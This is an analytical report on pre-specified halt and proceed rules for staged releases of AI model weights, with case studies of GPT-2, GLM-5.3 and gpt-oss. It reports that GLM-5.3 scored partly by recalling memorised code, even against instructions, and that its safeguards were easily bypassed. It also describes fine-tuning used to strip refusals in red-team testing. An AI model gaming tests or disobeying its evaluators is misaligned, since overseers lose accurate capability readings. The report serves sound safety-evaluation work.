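# Pre-specified halt and proceed criteria for staged releases of AI model weights

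## Staged weight release and the decision to halt or proceed

A developer can release an AI model in stages and use what happens after each stage to decide whether to begin the next. Pre-specified halt and proceed criteria are rules, written before a stage begins, that define which findings would stop the release and which would let it continue. These rules matter most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can take published weights back.

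Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to an input. Most people who use AI never handle them. They use hosted access, either typing into a web page or using software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return an answer. This lets the developer filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Published weights are files that anyone can download. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explains that people can adapt a model with published weights to purposes its developer never planned and run it on their own machines without sharing their data. The developer can neither see nor moderate what they do.

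Much of this adaptation, known as fine-tuning, is harmless, such as further training on a language that the original data covered poorly. But fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

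### Two ways to stage a release

A developer can stage a release by size or by access. To stage by size, the developer trains several versions of a model and publishes their weights in order, from smallest to largest. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). To stage by access, the developer gradually lets more people use a single model, typically starting with hosted use by vetted partners, then hosted use by the public, then a public download. Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it opened first to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

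The choice between staging by size and staging by access affects what the developer can learn. With staging by size, the developer releases the weights of smaller models first and can study how people use them without restrictions, but it has to guess how far its findings apply to the larger model. A dangerous skill that only the largest model has won't appear in the earlier stages. With staging by access, the developer observes the model it means to publish, but under conditions that will end once the weights are published. Partners who query a hosted model with its filters running can't report on what someone could make of it after a week of fine-tuning, unless the developer lets them fine-tune it.

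Both methods need time between stages. Solaiman describes the interval as a period for monitoring malicious use and researching possible harms, and estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### What a halt can still protect

A developer can shut down a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, which have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). According to NTIA, the French company Mistral AI distributed one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face offer developers little more control. Z.ai's page there for *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows 410,074 downloads in a month and links to 37 compressed versions, and deleting the page would not remove the copies already on other people's machines. Developers who favour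 openness accept that release is permanent. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods and describes release as irreversible.

A halt can prevent only the stages that have not yet happened. When a developer releases the weights of progressively larger models, every stage is permanent. Stopping before the largest model keeps that one back, but the smaller ones remain in circulation, along with any harm they can do. When a developer instead widens access to a model in stages, the hosted stages can be reversed but publication of the weights cannot, so the last decision before publication matters far more than the earlier ones.

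A download restricted to vetted users looks like a reversible stage, since the developer chooses who takes part, but each participant then holds a copy. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share files within their own circles. Gating still slows the spread, but it seems safer for a release rule to treat the first download by any outsider as the irreversible step, whatever the developer calls the stage.

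### The parts of a release rule

Between stages, the developer decides whether to proceed to the next stage, hold (wait for specified further evidence) or halt (stop the release unless conditions for reopening it are met). A release rule specifies which option to take given what the developer has observed.

In a hypothetical example, a developer writes a release plan before opening a model to hosted use. Twenty security firms will use the hosted model for 60 days while an outside laboratory fine-tunes a copy to make it as good at cyberattacks as possible. The developer will publish the weights if that copy completes 5 or fewer of 40 test break-ins, and withhold them if it completes more. The laboratory will declare the result, and if it has not done so by day 60, the developer will delay publication.

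The observation in this rule is the number of completed break-ins within an observation window of 60 days. The threshold, the value at which the answer changes, is 5, and the consequence of crossing it is a halt. The laboratory is the adjudicator, the body that declares whether the model has crossed the threshold. The twenty security firms have no role in the rule because nothing they might report has a consequence. For their reports to count, a developer would have to write down what kind of report would change the decision.

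The final clause, which sets the default if nobody decides, is easy to leave out. It matters because laboratories run late and committees disagree about what a result means. If the default is to proceed, either problem makes the weights public, whereas a default to hold causes only a delay.

A developer can also tie the next stage to a date. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, it wrote that they would be available "soon in two weeks", as quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with no condition attached. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept to a date, and people who defend computer systems can plan around it. But if the developer learns something alarming about the model on day ten, a purely date-based rule still requires publication on day fourteen. In practice most developers would presumably stop, but they would then be following a second, unwritten rule, and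 outsiders cannot tell what that rule is or how bad the news would have to be. To get the benefits of both a date and a condition, a developer can name an earliest release date and a result that it must have by then.

### False alarms, misses and the likelihood ratio

A release rule can fail by halting a safe model (a false alarm) or by proceeding with a dangerous one (a miss). Safety is usually judged by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. A model that gives detailed help with something harmful may add little risk if equally helpful models are already free to download. NTIA adopted this standard but added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

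Suppose that experience with a test suggests the following rates.

| | Passes the test, so the release proceeds | Fails the test, so the release halts |
|---|---|---|
| Model is safe to release | 90% | 10% (false alarm) |
| Model is dangerous | 30% (miss) | 70% |

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change someone's belief that the model is safe. It is the probability of the result if the model is safe, divided by its probability if the model is dangerous. For a pass, that is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Someone who initially thought the model was 80% likely to be safe would put the odds at 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by 3, giving 12 to 1, or about 92%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 70%, or one seventh, which lowers the original odds to 4 to 7, or about 36%.

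A result that is equally probable whether or not the model is safe to release has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of its safety. The arrival of a scheduled date is such a result. If a developer would have published the weights after two weeks no matter what, their publication provides no information about the model.

Lowering the threshold for a halt from 6 completed break-ins to 3 would catch more dangerous models but also stop more safe ones. The right balance depends on how bad each error is, and largely on whether it can be reversed. A false alarm keeps a useful model from researchers, small companies and defenders, but the developer can still publish it later, whereas published weights can't be recalled after a miss. On a simple comparison of expected harm, odds of 12 to 1 that a model is safe justify proceeding only if a miss would be less than 12 times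 as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks releasing dangerous weights is a hundred times worse than a delay should want much stronger evidence than one pass on this test.

### What existing guidance leaves open

Official and academic guidance has recommended staged release for years without saying what should end a stage. The NTIA report explained that staging gives risks time to become apparent before access widens, though the report is now mainly of historical interest because President Trump has rescinded the executive order that commissioned it. A later chapter, *Policy Approaches*, listed mandatory staged release among the government's options. It cited a public comment by Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to withhold weights until no substantial harm had emerged over "a sufficient time period" and they had "a sufficient level of confidence" in their risk management, with no number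 or test to define either phrase.

NTIA's *Recommendations* asked the government to pair each risk with indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. This resembles a release rule, but NTIA meant it for deciding when the government should intervene in the market, and left the threshold values for later. NTIA also identified a problem for any such rule. Most research on what open models can do uses models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding weights may arrive only after their release.

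The catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a period of API access, perhaps followed by more safety training, after which developers can release the weights "if they are confident" that the model poses minimal systemic risk (roughly, risk to society at large). Because the criterion is the developer's own confidence, two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions and both would have followed the description. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately described measures without prescribing when to use them, but they also wrote the text for standards bodies to copy. A standard that copied this passage unchanged would also let the decision depend on the developer's confidence.

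More recent work has not closed this gap. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Özcan and colleagues interview a technical developer who proposes publishing papers first, then offering an API, then releasing the weights once people understand safety better. Özcan and colleagues want openness to be proportional to demonstrated safety, but report that the industry has no common standard for when to publish weights. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds.

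Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, go furthest. They recommend full release for models in a green zone, restricted or staged release for those in a yellow zone, and suspension for those in a red zone. A model enters the red zone by crossing specified red lines in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This gives a developer a reason to halt, but much less help with a model already in the yellow zone, where the developer has to decide whether the partners' stage went well enough to justify the next one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's capabilities, its likely users and its surroundings against society's ability to absorb harm. These factors are sensible, but a developer can make such a judgment after seeing the results, and an outsider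 would struggle to show that it was wrong.

### Whether staging is needed at all

One can reasonably doubt that staged release is worthwhile. Most releases go only a little beyond what other models can already do, so staging them gains little. A developer also has little to learn from a cautious first stage if it has already tested thoroughly, left a margin for whatever the tests missed, made the safeguards hard to trick and set up monitoring for misuse. Some evidence supports the first point. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts an August 2025 assessment in which OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge of the kind that could help someone make a weapon. Other leading open-weight models performed comparably, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little of that knowledge from anyone.

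The doubt about staging is more persuasive for hosted models than for published weights. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor their use and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, so neither protection can replace staging. The developer must then rely on testing before release and the margin for error, and a mistake in either is permanent. The steps in capability between models can also be large. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting security flaws, with the same underlying base model, and that its cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. Tse and colleagues warn that even small steps can add up over a series of releases. They also suggest only light measures for models well below the frontier, and the sceptics are probably right about those models. The case for stages, and for a written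 rule between them, is strongest when the weights would give the public something it does not already have.

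## What happened in two staged releases: GPT-2 and GLM-5.3

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by size in 2019, and Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by access in 2026. Each company said in advance that it would use the time between stages to look for problems, and each later published everything it had planned to. The relevant questions for designing a release rule are how each company used the evidence to reach its decision, and whether the same evidence could have led it to stop.

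### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, in four steps. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, the individual values that make up a model's weights.

| Date | Model published |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters (124M) |
| May 2019 | 355M |
| August 2019 | 774M |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion (1.5B) |

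A developer that stages a release by model size usually has to guess about the largest model. OpenAI reduced this problem by working with four research organisations, which studied the unpublished 1.5B model as well as the 774M one. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might misuse the model, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. OpenAI therefore had better evidence than many later developers have had, because it covered the model OpenAI meant to release and some of it came from fine-tuned versions.

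OpenAI did not specify what the evidence would have to show for it to halt or proceed with the GPT-2 release. When it published the 774M model in August, it planned to release the 1.5B model in a few months, but added that "findings from a partner, or malicious usage of our 774M model, could change this". It gave no threshold for either kind of evidence, so a reader in August could not have known whether one spam campaign would be enough to stop the release, or what a partner would have to find.

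The evidence OpenAI had in August was mostly worrying. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had shown people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one cohort judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a disinformation operation would. Other researchers had found that articles from a similar system, GROVER, could be more plausible than propaganda written by people. OpenAI said these results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

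Another concern was detection, because if software could reliably spot machine-written text, websites could filter it out and convincing fakes would matter less. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but existing methods reached the low to mid-90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. The required accuracy is high because people write most of the text on most websites. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

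### The November decision

By November the Cornell team had scored the credibility of text from three of the models out of 10. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model.

OpenAI also reported that a new detector caught about 95% of the 1.5B model's output, which it considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

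OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to these findings. Although other organisations had released larger models since August, it said it was finishing its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release. This is an odd reason to proceed, since a release that stopped at 774M because of the partners' findings would have been at least as useful a test case, and a developer that wants to demonstrate a full staged release has an incentive not to stop partway.

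| | GPT-2, August to November 2019 |
|---|---|
| Observations named in advance | Partners' findings; malicious use of the 774M model |
| Thresholds | None |
| Adjudicator | None named; OpenAI decided |
| Window | "A few months"; about three in practice |
| Outcome | OpenAI published the 1.5B weights |

### What a rule written in August would have decided

OpenAI could have written a threshold into its August post. Each hypothetical rule below draws on a concern OpenAI raised that year, but the credibility thresholds are invented.

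| Halt the 1.5B release if... | Evidence in November | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| its text scores above 6.5 out of 10 for credibility | 6.91 | Halt |
| its credibility is more than 0.5 above the 774M model's | 0.19 above | Proceed |
| the best detector is less than 99.9% accurate | About 95% of its text detected | Halt |
| anyone documents serious misuse of the 774M model | No strong evidence | Proceed |
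| a partner can fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda | Middlebury did so | Halt |

The first two rules give opposite results when applied to the same survey. One is based on how convincing the model is, and the other on how much more convincing it is than the model already in circulation. In August OpenAI emphasised how close GPT-2 came to real journalism, and in November it emphasised how little the last step added. Both considerations are sensible, but nothing OpenAI had written in August committed it to either.

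There is a good argument for the November reading, because nobody could recall the 774M weights and the last decision risked only the harm that the 1.5B model would add. But that argument makes the previous decision, to release the 774M model, the more important one. The step from 355M to 774M raised credibility by 0.65, more than three times as much as the final step did, and OpenAI announced it in the same post that said the evidence was making it more cautious. Tse and colleagues warned that small steps can add up in this way.

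None of this shows that publishing the 1.5B model was a mistake. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights might have achieved little. Some of the rules in the table would also have been bad. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, so a developer waiting for 99.9% accuracy might have waited indefinitely. In 2019, developers had little experience to suggest which measurement needed a threshold, which is a reasonable excuse for having no rule. But without a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI based its decision on the findings or interpreted them to suit its plan.

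### GLM-5.3: two weeks in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It published its test results the same day. The first two columns of scores come from Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*. The third shows the figures Z.ai gave for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

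| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built from real software bugs, each requiring a model to write an input that triggers the bug. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each step towards taking control of the program. ExploitGym has 869 tasks that require a working attack. GLM-5.3 improved most on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which involve building an attack, but these are also the two tests where it remained well behind Mythos 5.

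The most alarming facts about the model's abilities were public from the first day, so the two-week delay had to serve another purpose. Z.ai stated the plan in one sentence of its launch post, quoted in *GLM-5.3*, an article by the software firm noze: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". Baptista and Chen reported that the release would come after Z.ai had completed its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards, and TechNode (2026) similarly mentioned an additional safety evaluation.

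These reports describe work that Z.ai would finish before publishing, but no result that the work had to produce. Under the reported wording, Z.ai could have completed an assessment, found the safeguards useless, and still published on time.

Z.ai's model card, reporters' accounts of the launch and the sentences they quoted from the launch post contain no pass mark for the evaluation, no results from the two weeks, and no mention of who approved publication. Z.ai may have set a private condition or published its findings elsewhere, so the absence of a rule from these sources does not show that Z.ai had none.

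| | GLM-5.3, 14 to 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Observations named in advance | Security assessments, with no particular finding specified |
| Thresholds | None found |
| Adjudicator | None found |
| Window | Two weeks |
| Outcome | Z.ai published the weights on 28 August; no evaluation results found |

### What the partners were doing

Z.ai did have serious security researchers working with the model. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists teams from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. By launch day, the teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

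This work showed what GLM-5.3 could do for defenders, but it did not test whether the weights were safe to publish. The number of flaws found is not clear evidence either way, because a model that finds many flaws is a powerful new tool for defenders and, once the weights are out, for attackers too.

When noze checked Z.ai's public register on 18 August, the partners had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws, and the rest were still secret pending disclosure. Ten days later, anyone could download the model. A useful criterion for publication would have been how many of the serious flaws the software's maintainers had repaired. That would have tied the length of the delay to its purpose, and outsiders could have followed the count on the register.

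The safeguards Z.ai was strengthening are less convincing. Baptista and Chen describe three layers: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to refuse malicious tasks. As with any published model, the first two would remain on the developer's servers, and fine-tuning could remove the third. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, which is easy to enforce on its own servers but very hard to enforce once people can download the weights. On launch day, according to Axios, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

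Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote its risk guidelines with Z.ai, told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Wagner took this as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Z.ai kept to the date it had set. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, is less favourable. It contrasts Z.ai's restriction, which was always going to expire, with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

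### What outsiders found after the weights were public

The first official assessment came on 17 September, 20 days after publication, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date. It put the model about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

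Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos.

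Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Its comparison of GLM-5.3 with its own models therefore deserves particular caution. The basic finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to accept, because anyone with the weights can check it and Irregular, an AI security firm, saw something similar. Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm set.

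Irregular's main test consisted of 13 simulated attacks in which each step depended on the one before, such as breaking into one application and using it to reach other machines on the network. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

Irregular also found a problem that affects how much weight a release rule should put on some cyber scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A high score on such a test may partly reflect what the model saw in training, and be a weaker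 guide to how it would do on unfamiliar software. In another test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though the researchers had told it not to.

### How one evaluator nearly missed it

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own results on 30 October, and they show the risk of letting a single test score decide a release. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on the institute's run of ExploitBench, well below the 2.80 it had measured for the older GLM-5.2. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) explains that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model never called the tool that submits an attack for marking, so it scored nothing on them whatever it had worked out.

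The institute changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 now scored 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2. It reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. A rule that allowed publication below, say, 4 points would have permitted it by a wide margin after the first run but blocked it after the second.

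The error was noticed because the result looked wrong compared with two other scores. Z.ai's published score works out at about 8.70 points, and CAISI had reported about 9.8, counting the best of three attempts at each task. An evaluator testing an unreleased model may have no such figures to compare with. The agreement between the three results also counts in Z.ai's favour, since its claims about the model's capability held up when outsiders checked them.

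The institute cautioned that it had tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and that all the flaws were already known. But it also warned that failing to observe a capability under one set of conditions does not show that a model lacks it, because people with the weights can change the tools and instructions. Such findings go out of date quickly. In its previous report, on 2 October, the institute described the spread of advanced attack-writing ability to open-weight models as limited, based on GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for five weeks.

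### What Z.ai could have known by 28 August

These findings all came from testing the model and did not depend on watching the public use the weights. Z.ai had the model throughout, so it could have run comparable tests itself or given a copy to someone who would.

| Later finding | Could Z.ai have had it before publishing? |
|---|---|
| CAISI: most cyber-capable open-weight model | Largely did; its own scores of 14 August pointed the same way |
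| Anthropic: safeguards bypassed 64% to 100% of the time | Yes, by testing the version it was about to publish |
| Irregular: 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, no refusals | Yes, by giving a tester the weights |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute: 8.34 on ExploitBench | Yes; its own score was already close |

The finding about safeguards should have mattered most, because Z.ai had given strengthening safeguards as a reason for the delay. It was also the most predictable. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI had warned that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist ordinary attempts to trick the model (NIST, 2026). Z.ai may have run tests like Anthropic's during the two weeks and decided that the results were acceptable. If so, publishing the results would have let outsiders judge that decision.

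Outsiders had less opportunity to find these things before the release. Developers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API by 18 August, but a refusal there might have come from the company's filters rather than the model.

Two weeks was also a short time for an outside evaluation. CAISI published 20 days after the weights came out, Anthropic after 32, and the other two after about two months. Computation can't have taken much of that time. The Japanese institute's final run of GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679. The rest of the time presumably went on arranging the work, finding mistakes like the one with the submission tool, and writing up the results. An evaluator that had agreed on the tests before 14 August could have done much of this in advance.

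The more awkward problem is that Z.ai was still changing the safeguards before the deadline, so a test on the third day might have described a version that was never published. To get a result that applied to the published weights, Z.ai would have had to stop making changes several days before the deadline and give evaluators the final version. It would also have needed a default decision in case they found a problem on the last day.

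Even with the results in hand, whether Z.ai had to halt the release would have depended on how it had written the rule. If it had promised to halt when simple techniques defeated the safeguards more than half the time, Anthropic's lowest figure would have required a halt. If it had instead promised to publish only if the model was at least five months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, CAISI's estimate of four months would have required a halt. But Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, would have permitted release, so Z.ai would also have had to specify whose estimate counted.

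## Which observations count

OpenAI and Z.ai both named the kinds of evidence they would gather before their last stages, but did not say how they would measure it. Two honest teams could reach opposite conclusions from a "security assessment" of the same model, and a developer could then choose the conclusion it preferred.

### Specifying an observation

For each observation, a release rule must specify what is measured, the test and its settings, how hard testers try to draw out the capability, who runs the test, when the observation period starts and ends, and how missing or spoiled data are handled. The table compares a vague specification with a usable one for the same observation of an invented model with some hacking ability. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

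| | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Cyber capability" | Number of runs, out of 10, in which the model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help |
| Test and settings | "Standard benchmarks" | A named network that the developer has never seen, a fixed list of tools, and up to 100 million tokens per run |
| Effort | "Rigorous testing" | Four engineers, 25 working days and $1 million of computing, with fine-tuning allowed |
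| Who runs it | "Outside experts" | A named laboratory with its own copy of the final weights |
| Window | "Before release" | Opens when the laboratory receives the final weights and closes 40 days later |
| Missing or spoiled data | Nothing | The laboratory repeats crashed runs and switches to a reserve network if the solution has leaked; fewer than 10 valid runs means a hold |

The network in the usable version resembles "The Last Ones", an existing test network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of runs and the token limit for that test and for a set of 70 shorter tasks, on which each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. Another laboratory could set up a comparable test from this description.

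The choice of what to measure can by itself determine whether a model meets a criterion. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its hosted launch and before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Under a rule based on the average, this result would count as getting about halfway. A rule based on whether the model can finish at all would count it as a success, and seems closer to what matters because an attacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts.

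The right amount of effort depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends describing that attacker in writing before the evaluation, as researchers do with the analysis plan for a clinical trial. It lists six attributes to specify: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A developer who doesn't specify them can test against a novice working for a weekend and report the result as if it covered a funded team working for a year.

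Spoiled test data need their own rule, because developers may be tempted to declare a test faulty only after seeing an unwelcome score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, which the company then built from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor. This was a good fix, but a release rule would also name the reserve test, and the signs of contamination that trigger its use, before anyone has seen a score.

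### Worst-case fine-tuning: the gpt-oss study

A worst-case fine-tuning test is the closest a developer can get, before publication, to observing what other people could do with the weights. The best-documented example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its publication in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will change it before using it.

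Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's training methods on a near-final version of the model. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

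The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3, and, in biology, with human experts. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. A model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

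| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of noise | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below |
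| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better | Below |

Fine-tuning made much less difference in cybersecurity. The specially trained version improved slightly on professional-level challenges, by an amount that could have been chance, and stayed below o3. Other ways of drawing out more capability added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up early or mishandling tools, which training on hacking did little to cure. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. (Accounts differ on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues imply that they did, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports on the release version, says that no model solved a network even with them.)

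The comparison with other open-weight models has two weaknesses, which have opposite effects on how much risk gpt-oss appears to add. First, OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already get from them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. Second, the list of comparison models grew during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 and added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them partway through. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that finished its tests before those releases, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology because of the two added models. Counting them is fair, since their weights were already public. But the finding depended partly on when OpenAI stopped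 adding models, so a rule based on marginal risk should give a date on which the comparison list closes.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but that the final judgement about risk was holistic and also drew on threat models and available safeguards. When Wallace et al. (2026) published the study under the same title at a machine-learning conference, they no longer mentioned the decision in the abstract, and wrote that the results had led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited.

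### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed a draft of its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the evaluation organisation METR. These reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones, and turned down the other three urgent ones. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, wrote a new test whose answers were not online, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability.

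| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| In every evaluation, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had tried this in some places and expected little more from full reruns |
| Drop ProtocolQA, the test on published procedures, from the capability thresholds, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly | The test gave a signal that no other test did |
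| Measure how far an open model could supply the answers that closed models refuse to give | Closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless questions, so the result would say little about real malicious tasks |

These are defensible reasons, though the first refusal is a little uncomfortable in a study that set out to find the maximum.

A disagreement about a fourth recommendation matters more for a release rule. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. The model card lists this recommendation as adopted, but METR (2025) considered it only partially addressed because OpenAI had still not published what a model would have to score. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. OpenAI may well have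 followed a strict rule, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

OpenAI would consider only advice from the reviewers that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft. The study did not cover some possibilities, including a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, retraining the model for legitimate reasons and then publishing the result for anyone to use.

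### What has changed since August 2025

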